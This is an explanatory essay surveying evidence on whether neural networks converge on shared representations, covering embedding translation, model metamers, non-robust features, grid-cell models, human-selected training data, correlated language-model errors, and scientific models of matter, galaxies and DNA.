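### Translating between text encoders

A *text encoder* is a network that turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different encoders normally produce incompatible lists. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate between two encoders' lists without giving it any passage encoded by both. It converts each encoder's lists into a shared format and then into the other encoder's format. Without matched examples, it has to rely on the overall arrangement of the lists, much as Schnaus and colleagues did when they matched pictures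 to words.

When vec2vec translated embeddings from an encoder called Granite to one called GTR, the closest real GTR embedding belonged to the right passage 99% of the time. The right passage had an average rank of 1.19, compared with about 4,169 for a naive baseline, which is roughly what random guessing among 8,000 passages would give.

A second baseline shows why the choice of score matters. It used *optimal transport*, which matches two clouds of points with the least total mismatch. In translation to an encoder called GTE, the baseline's lists had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to the correct ones, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. Vec2vec scored 0.87. But the baseline almost never identified the right passage, while vec2vec did so 95% of the time.

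This agreement extends to individual passages, which makes it much finer than any found between pictures and text. However, the encoders are all transformers that learned from large collections of human text to put related passages close together, so we can infer little from their agreement about what would happen under a very different objective or architecture. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the same idea to recordings from different people's brains, where shared biology is an obvious explanation for any success.

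### Model metamers

Two networks can respond alike to ordinary photographs and still respond very differently to other images. One way to check for this is to look for different inputs that produce the same response in a network. Scientists call such inputs *metamers*. For example, a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look the same to us because they have the same effect on our three kinds of colour receptor.

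A *model metamer* is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activity as a real one in a chosen layer of a network. To make one for a photograph *x*, the experimenter adjusts the pixels of another image *x*′ until the layer's response to it, *f*(*x*′), nearly matches the response to the photograph, *f*(*x*). For a layer that only added two numbers, (3, 5) and (7, 1) would be metamers because both add up to 8.

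*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which Feather and colleagues made metamers for more than a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. People could recognise some of the metamers from early layers, but those from late layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Metamers for two networks that recognise spoken words were just as hard to identify.

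Feather and colleagues also tried self-supervised objectives, pictures with altered textures, and *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. Adversarial training helped most, but no method made the late-layer metamers fully recognisable. This difference between networks and people therefore persists across quite large changes in objective and architecture.

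*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that other networks, like people, become much worse at classifying metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks. Part of what a network treats as equivalent must therefore be peculiar to that network rather than shared by networks in general.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. The researchers adjusted one image to suit several convolutional networks, switching networks every few steps, and could get natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. This resembles Levins's intersection of independent lies, because an image that has to work for several networks can't depend on the quirks of one.

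Metamers also make networks look stranger than some other tests do. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used a method that moves an image much further from the original while preserving the network's response. For ordinary networks, images made this way from late layers were much easier to recognise than metamers from the same layers. The noise-like metamers show that a network accepts some images that people would reject, but it may still use the features people use.

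### Predictive features that people don't see

The same adversarial example often fools many networks, so it is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to *non-robust features* in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. These features are patterns that help predict what a picture shows, but that people can't make sense of and tiny alterations can reverse.

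Their best-known experiment used pictures with labels that look wrong. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog very slightly so that a network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". In one version they chose the new labels at random, so the visible animal gave no clue to the label. A new network trained on these pictures still learned to classify unaltered photographs well. It can't have learned about cats from the visible dogs, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alteration added.

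These patterns are a hard case for the view that agreement comes from the world. They are in the data, they predict the right category for new photographs, and many networks find them. They look natural by the test of convergence, yet people don't use them. A defender of the view could reply that the patterns belong to photographs and not to cats, perhaps because of how cameras record fur. But the same doubt would then apply to other features that networks trained on photographs agree on.

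It is also hard to reconcile with the view that agreement comes from similar learners. These features help classify new photographs correctly, which they should not do if networks shared them only because of their design. The networks' similarity may explain why they rely on these features, but not why the features work.

Pluralists have an easier answer. An animal needs to recognise things in changing light and from different angles, so fragile cues are of little use to it. Training rewards a classifier for using any cue that works on still photographs, including fragile ones. If that is right, changing the classifier's objective should change how useful those cues are to it.

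*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features extracted from classifiers were much less useful to networks with self-supervised objectives. This suggests that many of these features are shortcuts for classification, not features that every capable vision network would learn. They are also only part of the explanation for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network's weights.

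An experimenter could test whether the patterns come from the camera by photographing the same animals with very different cameras. If a pattern predicted "cat" in only one camera's photographs, it would come from that camera. If it predicted "cat" in all of them, cats might have a visible property that people overlook.

### The dispute about grid cells

Grid cells seemed to be an example of brains and artificial networks independently reaching the same unusual solution. Each *grid cell* in a mammal's brain fires at many locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module share the same lattice spacing, and the spacing increases by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. *Place cells*, in a neighbouring region, each fire at one or a few seemingly random locations.

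Many researchers think grid cells help with *path integration*, working out where you are from your own speed and direction, as when crossing a dark room. Several teams trained networks to do this and found units that fired in grid-like patterns. If the task alone had produced the grids, they would be a strong candidate for a representation that any learner with this task would find. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, added a mathematical theory that linked the trained networks to older models whose connections researchers had set by hand.

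In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how much the result depended on other choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, given a starting position and a series of velocities. They varied the architecture, the training method, the random starting weights and the output format. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which favoured the original claim.

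Most of the networks learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit had a high enough grid score.

The format of the answer made the difference. Networks that reported their position as coordinates, or as a distance and an angle, did not develop grids. Neither did networks whose output units each had a favourite location and responded less the further away they were. Grids appeared when the required response was a central bump surrounded by a dip:

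response = *α*ₑ exp(−*r*² / 2*σ*ₑ²) − *α*ᵢ exp(−*r*² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

Here *r* is the distance from the unit's favourite location. *α*ₑ and *σ*ₑ set the height and width of the bump, and *α*ᵢ and *σ*ᵢ set the depth and width of the dip.

The dip gives the required answers a characteristic spacing. We can describe any such response as a sum of waves of different lengths, and in a plain bump the longest waves are strongest. Subtracting a wider bump of the right depth weakens them, so medium-length waves dominate. A network can then produce its answers from units that vary at that wavelength, and three such waves crossing at 60° make a triangular lattice.

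Even with a dip, the grids were fragile. The formula described in the text of earlier papers produced no grids, and their code used a slightly different one. Schaeffer and colleagues then trained 1,086 networks with settings for which Sorscher and colleagues' theory predicted lattices. Only one had better grid scores than networks trained with the formula in the code, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not reproduce that result.

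The grids also lacked important properties of real ones. Their spacing depended on the bump width the programmer chose, and almost every network had one module instead of several. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers had built the grids into the target without saying so, and that networks would probably not have predicted grid cells if biologists had not already discovered them.

*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher and colleagues, 2023) maintains that networks trained on path integration do develop hexagonal grids if their firing rates can't be negative, and it offers a theory of when and why this happens. It also reports that the trained networks fit recordings from real neurons significantly better than models designed by hand. *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona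 and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that networks almost never learn grids unless researchers insert them through separate mechanisms.

The two sides seem to disagree more about whether the conditions that produce grids are reasonable than about what those conditions are. If the firing of real place cells dipped around each favourite location, requiring such a dip would make the network more like the brain. Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells have no such dip and that their firing fields vary much more in size. This is a strong objection to the claim that the task alone produces grids, but it doesn't refute the more modest claim that path integration produces them together with other constraints. Later models that combine path integration with an efficient, nonlinear code for position develop several grid modules.

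Here, the format of the answer counts as part of the objective, because it determines which errors training reduces. A seemingly minor change to the objective was therefore enough to remove a representation that had looked universal. Nearly all the networks still represented their position accurately, as training required, but they didn't all represent it in the same way.

### Which results survive which changes

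The broad features that vision networks share with people persist across most changes to the objective or architecture. The exact form of a representation depends more on the objective.

| Result | When the architecture changes | When the objective changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vision networks share broad features that people recognise | Mostly survives | Survives in part, and is weaker for tasks such as removing noise |
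| The most widely shared features resemble activity in the brain | Survives | Survives among the nine tasks Chen and Bonner compared |
| Networks accept noise-like metamers | Survives | Survives, but adversarial training reduces the effect |
| Networks use predictive features that people don't see | Often survives | Weakens greatly under self-supervised objectives |
| Networks trained to navigate develop grids | Uncommon across the four designs tested | Usually fails when the format of the answer changes |

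The architectures in these experiments cover a narrow range, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their 162 networks may not represent all the ways a system could learn to see. The shared features don't depend on whether a network is a transformer or a convolutional network, but they could still depend on something both have in common, such as training by gradient descent.

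## Whether human-made training data explains the agreement

Nearly all the networks compared so far, whatever their objective or architecture, learned from pictures people took or text people wrote. People chose which scenes to photograph, pointed the camera at what interested them, decided which pictures to keep and sometimes wrote captions. Networks trained on the web may therefore agree because they have all learned the same human choices.

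### How choices get into the data

Let *p*(*x*) be how often a scene *x* occurs in the world, and *s*(*x*) the probability that someone records and publishes it. A network trained on published pictures encounters the scene with frequency

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *s*(*x*) / Σ *p*(*x*′) *s*(*x*′)

where the sum covers all scenes. Two networks trained on samples from *q* can agree perfectly and still both be wrong about *p*. The mathematical argument that Huh and colleagues give for convergence would work just as well with *q*, but the networks would then converge on which events people publish together.

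Suppose half of all scenes contain a dog and half contain grass, and the two are unrelated. People publish 40% of the scenes that show a dog on grass and 10% of all the others. Grass then appears in 80% of the published pictures of dogs, but in only 50% of the published pictures without one. Every network trained on these pictures will learn to associate dogs with grass, and training more networks or adding more pictures selected the same way will not correct the mistake.

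But the dogs in this example are real, and a network could form a category of dogs under almost any pattern of publishing that included enough of them. Human choice can distort what a network associates with a category without creating the category. The objection counts against natural categories only if the category would disappear when *s* changed.

### Brain recordings and three kinds of image

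*Representing Beauty* (2025) responds to the objection by arguing that shared data sets can't be the whole cause, because networks also develop representations similar to those in human brains. This argument is weaker than it appears, because people spend their lives looking at the kinds of scenes they photograph, so a brain and a network trained on photographs have had similar input.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested how much that input matters. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, varying its size, training length and image type. They then compared the networks with brain scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes, and with magnetic recordings of brain activity from four other people. The magnetic recordings track timing more precisely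 than the scans.

Their main measure was an *encoding score*. They fitted a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers to the activity at each point in the brain and used it to predict the response to new pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Training raised the largest network's average score from 0.03 to 0.09. These averages are low because they include many parts of the brain that the network predicts badly; at the best-predicted point the score was 0.45. In a separate comparison of four network sizes, the score rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million adjustable numbers to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. This fiftyfold increase in size had a much smaller effect than training did.

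Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design on ten million images each. One set was "human-centric", drawn from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, another contained satellite images, and the third contained microscope images of cells. All three networks became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on human-centric images scored highest. It also did best on two measures of whether a network's layers follow the same order as the brain's regions and the timing of the brain's responses. The researchers show these differences in graphs and report that they are statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but don't state their size in the text.

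The result supports the objection to some extent, but the three sets differ in more than human choice. Satellite images don't show dogs' faces, whoever decides where to point the satellite. The brain experiments also used pictures of ordinary scenes, which were unlike the images used to train the satellite and cell networks. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), a later version of the paper, suggests recording people's brains while they look at other kinds of images. It does not establish whether the advantage comes from simple properties such as colour and texture or from the meaning of the scenes. Simple properties probably contribute, because the advantage extended to the first visual area of the cortex, which responds mainly to features such as edges.

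The encoding score may also hide differences between networks. Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* and found that many scored about equally well despite clearly different representations. This led them to suggest that the standard methods of linking networks to brains may be too flexible.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

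Two language models may give the same correct answer simply because it is correct, but agreement on a wrong answer needs another explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models agree on wrong answers in two public collections of multiple-choice results.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
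|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HuggingFace, models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, architecture and size. This weakens one of Huh and colleagues' arguments for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that growing agreement among more capable networks is a sign that they are approaching reality.

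Shared training data would explain these errors, but so would the questions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had read different books might fall for the same one. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Random choice is therefore too low a baseline. A better one would be how often two people who both get a question wrong choose the same answer.

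Whatever the cause, agreement between two such models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time and each question has four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would share a wrong answer on 1.3%, so an answer they agreed on would be wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on will then be wrong about 8% of the time. That is still better than the 20% error rate of one model alone, but about four times the rate with independent errors.

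Shared data can't explain all the similarity between language models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained models with random weights have more similar representations than trained ones. It attributes the agreement remaining after training to a mixture of shared architecture and shared data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds signs of both influences. Three models with similar designs were more alike on CKA than any of them was to a model of another design, but the nearest-neighbour score didn't separate them in this way. The paper suggests that shared data is the likelier explanation for most of the models, but says its results can't settle the question.

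### Video from a child's head

A camera worn on a small child's head records whatever is in front of the child, without anyone composing the picture. The best-known collection, SAYCam, comes from three children who wore cameras for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) explains that the project encouraged families to record one hour at a fixed time and the other at a random time, which limited their ability to choose interesting moments. One child, known as S, provided 194 hours of video between the ages of 6 and 30 months.

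In *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), Orhan, Gupta and Lake trained self-supervised networks on the raw video, then trained only a simple classifier on top, using labelled pictures of everyday objects from the child's surroundings. The classifier distinguished the categories with high accuracy and could recognise new examples after training on a handful. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake used newer networks with very general designs and concluded that a representative sample of a child's experience is enough to learn broadly useful visual representations.

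In these experiments, no photographer framed the video and no editor selected from it. If a network can learn from this video to tell a chair from a car, it doesn't need the centred, well-lit pictures that people upload. However, the classifier learned from human labels, so its success shows that the network had made the categories easy to separate, not that it would have picked them out without prompting. Accuracy also doesn't show that the network arranges pictures as web-trained networks do. A more direct test would give both kinds of network the same new pictures and compare which ones each network places closest together.

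Head-camera video still contains a good deal of human influence. The child lives among furniture and toys that people made, and looks at what adults hold up. The footage also depends on who wears the camera, and one worn by a fox in the same place would record different things. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes earlier recordings in which faces dominated what infants saw at first and hands became more prominent later.

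Vong and colleagues trained a network on the child's video together with the words people spoke nearby. *EgoBabyVLM* accepts that networks can learn to connect words with objects from such recordings, but says it is still unclear how robust and general this learning is. It uses a larger collection, BabyView, with 863 hours of video. Adding speech makes the training more like a child's, but it weakens the test of the objection because the words bring human categories back into the data.

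### Pictures of nothing

Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained networks on images generated by simple random processes rather than on photographs. In one process, called "dead leaves", a program scatters circles, triangles and rectangles of random sizes until they cover the canvas, so that some shapes partly hide others. Another produces noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as photographs, and similar colours and textures. A third feeds random numbers through an untrained image-generating network.

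The networks learned to give similar representations to two crops of the same image. Baradad and colleagues then froze them and trained a simple classifier to sort ImageNet's photographs into a thousand categories.

| Training images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.4% |
| Dead leaves | 20.0% |
| Noise with photograph-like statistics | 35.3% |
| Output of an untrained image generator | 38.1% |
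| Mixture of four kinds of generated image | 40.1% |
| Photographs of places | 55.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 67.5% |

Training on the mixture therefore produced about 70% of the improvement over random weights that training on photographs of places did, although the mixture contained no dogs, chairs or anything else people might choose to photograph. It still contained some information about photographs in general, because Baradad and colleagues designed several of the processes to imitate the statistics of photographs. Across the generated data sets, accuracy was higher when the images were statistically closer to the test photographs. Variety also mattered, and images from computer games could be realistic but too similar to one another to be good training data.

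Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) later compared such networks with human judgements in *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*. They trained transformers on abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs. In one test, people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a third. The best of these transformers agreed with them 82.4% of the time, within 0.9 percentage points of a network trained on photographs of places. Phillip Isola, the senior author of *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is a co-author of both studies.

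If real photographs add less than a point, much of the agreement about which pictures look alike may depend very little on the real world. This is evidence against human choice as the explanation, since nobody photographed or labelled the training images, but it is equally evidence against the idea that the learners reached this part of the agreement by discovering something about dogs or chairs. General properties of images, such as edges and overlapping surfaces, may be enough to produce it when combined with a shared objective and architecture.

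Training on abstract patterns worked less well for recognising kinds of object. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours, the best network trained on patterns was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for the one trained on photographs of places. They traced the gap to objects whose parts look different from one another. A network trained on photographs represents the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel similarly because they often appear together in its training images. The network trained on patterns had no wheels in its training images, so it treats the hub and spokes as unrelated.

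So a network can learn from noise which things look alike, but it needs data from the world to learn which different-looking things belong together. This second kind of knowledge matters more for natural categories, and human choices about the data could distort it the most, as with the dogs and the grass.

None of these tests directly compares the representations of noise-trained and photograph-trained networks. The vision networks in Huh and colleagues' study would allow this comparison, because many of them learned from Baradad and colleagues' synthetic images. Comparing networks of equal ability from the two groups would show how much of the agreement depends on photographs.

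### Are the choices themselves guided by the world?

A defender of natural categories can reply that human choices aren't arbitrary. People photograph dogs because dogs exist, and they have a word for them because knowing that something is a dog tells you a lot about it. Human data would then pass on the world's structure instead of replacing it. This is very plausible for dogs, but one could as easily say it about any category people care about, including dragons. The reply shows that human-made data are compatible with natural categories, but it doesn't provide evidence that any particular category is natural.

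To get that evidence, an experimenter would have to change *s* while keeping *p* the same. The experimenter could train one network on pictures that a town's residents had uploaded, and an identical network on pictures taken by cameras around the town at random times and in random directions. In the dog example, only half the random pictures with a dog would show grass, so the false association should vanish. If dogs still formed a category, it would not depend on what people chose to publish. The two sets would need the same number of clear views of dogs, since otherwise a failure to form the category might only mean that the random cameras had rarely photographed a dog.

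The experimenter could also test categories that people mostly ignore, such as species of beetle. If networks trained on unselected pictures agreed as much about beetle species as about equally distinct breeds of dog, human interest would be a poor explanation of the agreement. Unselected pictures would help less with chairs, because people made the chairs as well as the pictures. Categories that existed before people did, such as types of star, avoid this problem, although people still design the instruments that record them.

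## Whether models trained on scientific data find known natural categories

A telescope that surveys a region of the sky records every galaxy bright enough to detect, whether or not anyone would have chosen to photograph it. DNA sequences and the positions of atoms also depend less on human choices than web pictures and captions do. Researchers can compare the categories a network learns from such data with scientific categories, which have often been checked in several independent ways. If the network divides things up as scientists do, the habits of photographers are a less likely explanation for the agreement.

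People still decide where to point the instrument, which measurements to keep and how to prepare them for a network. In chemistry, much of the training data comes from calculations instead of instruments.

### Models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models, including models of molecules, materials and proteins and a few general language models. Some take as input a string of symbols that specifies how a molecule's atoms are connected. Others take the element and three-dimensional position of every atom. The protein models take either a protein's amino acid sequence or its folded structure. The main measure works like CKA but counts a pair of items only if one is among the other's 25 nearest neighbours in both models.

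Models with the same kind of input agreed most. String models and 3D models agreed less with each other, but still more than any language model and vision network had previously been found to agree. Agreement between protein-sequence and protein-structure models was nearly twice as strong as the best agreement between string and 3D models of small molecules.

The models' inputs overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across very different sensors would be. The small molecules in the test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so, as Edamadaka and colleagues point out, the list of bonds contains most of the relevant information about the shape. Both kinds of input also label every atom with its element, so a model that separates oxygen compounds from nitrogen compounds has not discovered those elements. The language models agreed well with the chemistry models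 when they received strings, but their representations were close to noise when they received lists of atomic coordinates.

Among models of materials, those that predicted a structure's energy more accurately also resembled the most accurate model more closely, as supporters of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis expect. However, the energies treated as correct come from density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave, and nearly all these models learned from one of two closely related versions of it. The models are converging on a very good human theory of matter, so if that theory has systematic errors, accurate models will share them.

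The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well but did not resemble the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that these models learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules. A rival model did much better on a more varied benchmark, which is some independent evidence for their conclusion. Without such evidence the argument would be circular, because a researcher who treats every accurate but unusual model as overfitted can never find a counterexample to convergence.

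The models' designers also supplied some of the physics. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and designers built this rule into some architectures. The Orb V3 architecture doesn't include the rule, but its designers trained one version with a penalty for breaking it. That version closely resembled the models with the built-in rule, while the version trained without the penalty did not.

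### Agreement on unfamiliar molecules

Most of the 3D models had learned from a collection of inorganic materials. On those materials, the weaker models differed from one another, and training data affected how similar models were more than architecture did. For example, models with the eSEN architecture were more like models with another architecture trained on the same data than like eSEN models trained on different data.

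Edamadaka and colleagues then tested the models on large, complex molecules unlike the ones most of them had learned from. Nearly all predicted energies badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information as one another. Compared with their results on familiar materials, the models agreed less on which molecules were close neighbours but more on the overall arrangement of the molecules. They also now grouped by architecture instead of by training data.

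The models agreed most about the overall arrangement of the molecules when they captured the least information about them. If every model represented only a molecule's size, for example, they would all order the molecules identically and agree perfectly. Someone who saw only the similarity scores might take this agreement for convergence on reality. Measuring how well the models predict a property of the same molecules guards against this mistake.

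### Galaxies through different instruments

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether neural networks share a representation of galaxies. They compared eleven families of networks, ranging from about ten million to tens of billions of parameters. The networks received images of the same galaxies from a ground-based survey and from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observes infrared light. One network received *spectra*, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength.

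The researchers first used *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. They fitted these probes to known values of a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation per unit of mass, and its redshift, which indicates its distance. Larger networks generally scored higher, with a rank correlation between size and probe score of 0.51 for the Webb images and 0.59 for the ground-based ones.

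They then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores, with the permutation correction. In networks with better probe scores, a galaxy's neighbours in one instrument's images more closely matched its neighbours in the other's. The same held when they compared the image networks with the spectrum network, using 18,600 galaxies. CKA showed no clear trend in most of the tests, which fits the Aristotelian hypothesis that networks share neighbourhoods but not an overall arrangement.

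Borrell and colleagues argue that images and spectra share essentially no low-level statistics, so the agreement must come from the physics of galaxies. But a colour image also records light at different wavelengths, though only in three broad bands, and a galaxy that looks red in the image has more light at the long-wavelength end of its spectrum. The networks could therefore agree to some extent by registering little more than colour. Colour depends partly on physical properties such as the age of a galaxy's stars, but the networks could agree about colour without having anything like an astronomer's concepts.

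A further experiment gives better evidence that the networks share those concepts. In 21 pairs of image networks, the researchers removed the directions the probes had found for mass, star formation and redshift. Agreement fell in every pair, but removing random directions did not lower it. The networks therefore share the quantities astronomers use, or closely related ones.

The DINOv3 family was an important exception to the trend. Agreement rose with size in 62% of 96 comparisons across all the networks, but in only 33% within the DINOv3 family and 74% without it. Borrell and colleagues reasonably suggest that the smaller DINOv3 networks, which learned by imitating one large network, grow closer to that network as their size increases, not to networks in general. But they left the family out of their later tests after seeing that it didn't fit, so the later correlations are probably somewhat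 inflated.

Only one of the image networks had trained mainly on galaxies, and it did no better than the general-purpose ones. The others must have represented galaxies using features learned mostly from everyday pictures and text, which weakens the case that the test avoids human-made data. General features of images may be enough to produce much of the agreement, as with the networks that learned from noise.

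The telescopes also affected the results. The probe directions for mass and redshift partly aligned in every network, as if distant galaxies tended to be massive. This link between distance and mass is mainly a selection effect, like the link between dogs and grass. A distant galaxy looks faint, so a telescope detects it only if it is very luminous, and luminous galaxies tend to be massive.

Mass and redshift also vary continuously, so these experiments test whether networks arrange galaxies similarly, not whether they draw boundaries in the same places. A better test of categories would use galaxy shapes, such as spiral and elliptical. Borrell and colleagues caution that convergence on shape may differ from convergence on the three properties they measured.

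### Genes and the tree of life

Biology has sharper divisions. Evo 2 is a network trained to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger of its two versions on 9.3 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*).

Brixi and colleagues also tested, without a probe, whether Evo 2 had learned which stop codons different organisms use. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and stop codons are the triplets that mark where the protein ends. Most species use TAA, TAG and TGA, but Mycoplasma bacteria use only the first two, and some single-celled organisms called ciliates use only TGA. The researchers inserted various triplets into the middle of genes and measured how much this lowered the probability the network assigned to the sequence. An early stop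 usually ruins a protein, so if the network has learned which triplets are stops, inserting one should lower the probability sharply. Evo 2's probabilities followed the correct code for each group, although for ciliates this required several thousand letters of surrounding DNA.

This is good evidence that the network uses the category of stop codons, because the category affects its predictions. The category is also hard to attribute to human habits, since cells used stop codons long before anyone studied them. However, Brixi and colleagues did influence the data by giving extra weight to regions around genes during the first phase of training, which may have made genes easier to learn.

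They also looked inside the network with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a set of 32,768. They searched for features that responded more strongly to stretches of DNA with a known label, and found some for genes, for the borders between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, and for common structures in the proteins that genes encode.

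The most ambitious claim is that Evo 2 has learned the tree of life. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of networks, reported this for more than 2,400 species of bacteria. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the result with 2,458 species:

1. Take several stretches of DNA from each species, covering about 5% of its genome.
2. Run them through the network and average the representations into one list of 4,096 numbers per species.
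3. Measure how far apart each pair of species is in the network.
4. Compare this with how far apart the two species are on a standard evolutionary tree.

The table gives the correlation between the two distances for three ways of carrying out the third step.

| Distance in the network | Goodfire | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the two lists | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path through neighbouring species | 0.78 | 0.38 |
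| Angle within ten directions chosen to fit the tree | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The second method adds up many short steps, each from one species to a close neighbour. This helps if the network represents small evolutionary distances accurately but distorts large ones.

The reproduction supports the general finding but not its strength. One possible reason is that it drew its species from three arbitrary portions of the database, which may cover some branches of the tree much better than others. If so, the score depends a good deal on which species are chosen.

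The scores of 0.98 and 0.50 are also hard to compare. With 4,096 numbers for each of only 2,458 species, one can usually find ten directions that arrange the species to fit almost any tree, including a false one. A good fit to the species used to choose the directions therefore means little. Goodfire addressed this by leaving whole branches of the tree out of the fitting and testing on those. The reproduction tested on the same species it had used for fitting, so its score of 0.38, which involved no fitting to the tree, is better evidence than its 0.50.

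A network could also place related bacteria together without representing their ancestry. Related species tend to use the four DNA letters in similar proportions and to prefer the same triplets among those that encode the same amino acid. These patterns help predict the next letter, so a network trained to predict it is likely to learn them. To test whether Evo 2 has learned anything more, an experimenter could arrange the same species by letter and triplet frequencies alone and see how well that arrangement matches the evolutionary tree.

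A more serious problem is that, in the later phase of training, the sequences included written labels giving each organism's place in the biological classification, about once every 131,000 letters. The reproduction kept these labels out of the DNA it tested, but Evo 2 had already been trained on them. We can't tell from these experiments whether it would have arranged the bacteria in the same way without that training.

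A network trained on different data provides a partial check. GenomeOcean is a transformer trained on DNA sequenced directly from environmental samples, which usually contain fragments from many unidentified species. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports a strong linear correspondence between its representations and those of Evo 2, which has a largely convolutional architecture. This makes it less likely that the agreement depends on one architecture or one curated collection. The result would bear more directly on the tree of life if the two networks were found to share the part of Evo 2's representations that matches the tree.

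If the networks do represent ancestry, that would be a good example of a natural category in Boyd's sense.

### What probes and clusters can show

An experimenter can fit a probe only to a quantity someone has already thought of, so probes will miss any category that a network has and scientists lack. Successful probes therefore show which human categories a network's representation contains, but not whether those are its main categories or a small fraction of them.

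Searching through many features also makes chance matches more likely. If each irrelevant feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeming to match a given label, about 33 of Evo 2's 32,768 features would match it by luck. Researchers can guard against this by choosing a feature on one set of data and testing it on another. Brixi and colleagues did something similar when they applied their gene features to the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. The features still marked out the parts of the mammoth's genes.

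Even a reliable probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that experimenters can often recover several different descriptions of the world from the same representation, and a probe can't show which guides the network's predictions.

An alternative is to cluster the representations and then look for what the members of each cluster have in common. But the clusters can reflect how people collected the data. Suppose a laboratory photographs cells treated with one drug on Monday and cells treated with another on Tuesday, when the lamp is slightly brighter. A network could separate the two groups by brightness alone. Biologists call this a *batch effect*. The laboratory could avoid it by photographing cells from both treatments on both days.

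### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer by giving it a new task and observing how it generalised. They had first trained it on ten million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of the planets and the sun in a different solar system. Its predictions of the next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

Newton's law would explain these orbits. It gives the force between a planet and its sun as

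*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If the network had been using something like this law to predict positions, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict forces. The researchers gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, but its predictions for the rest were poor.

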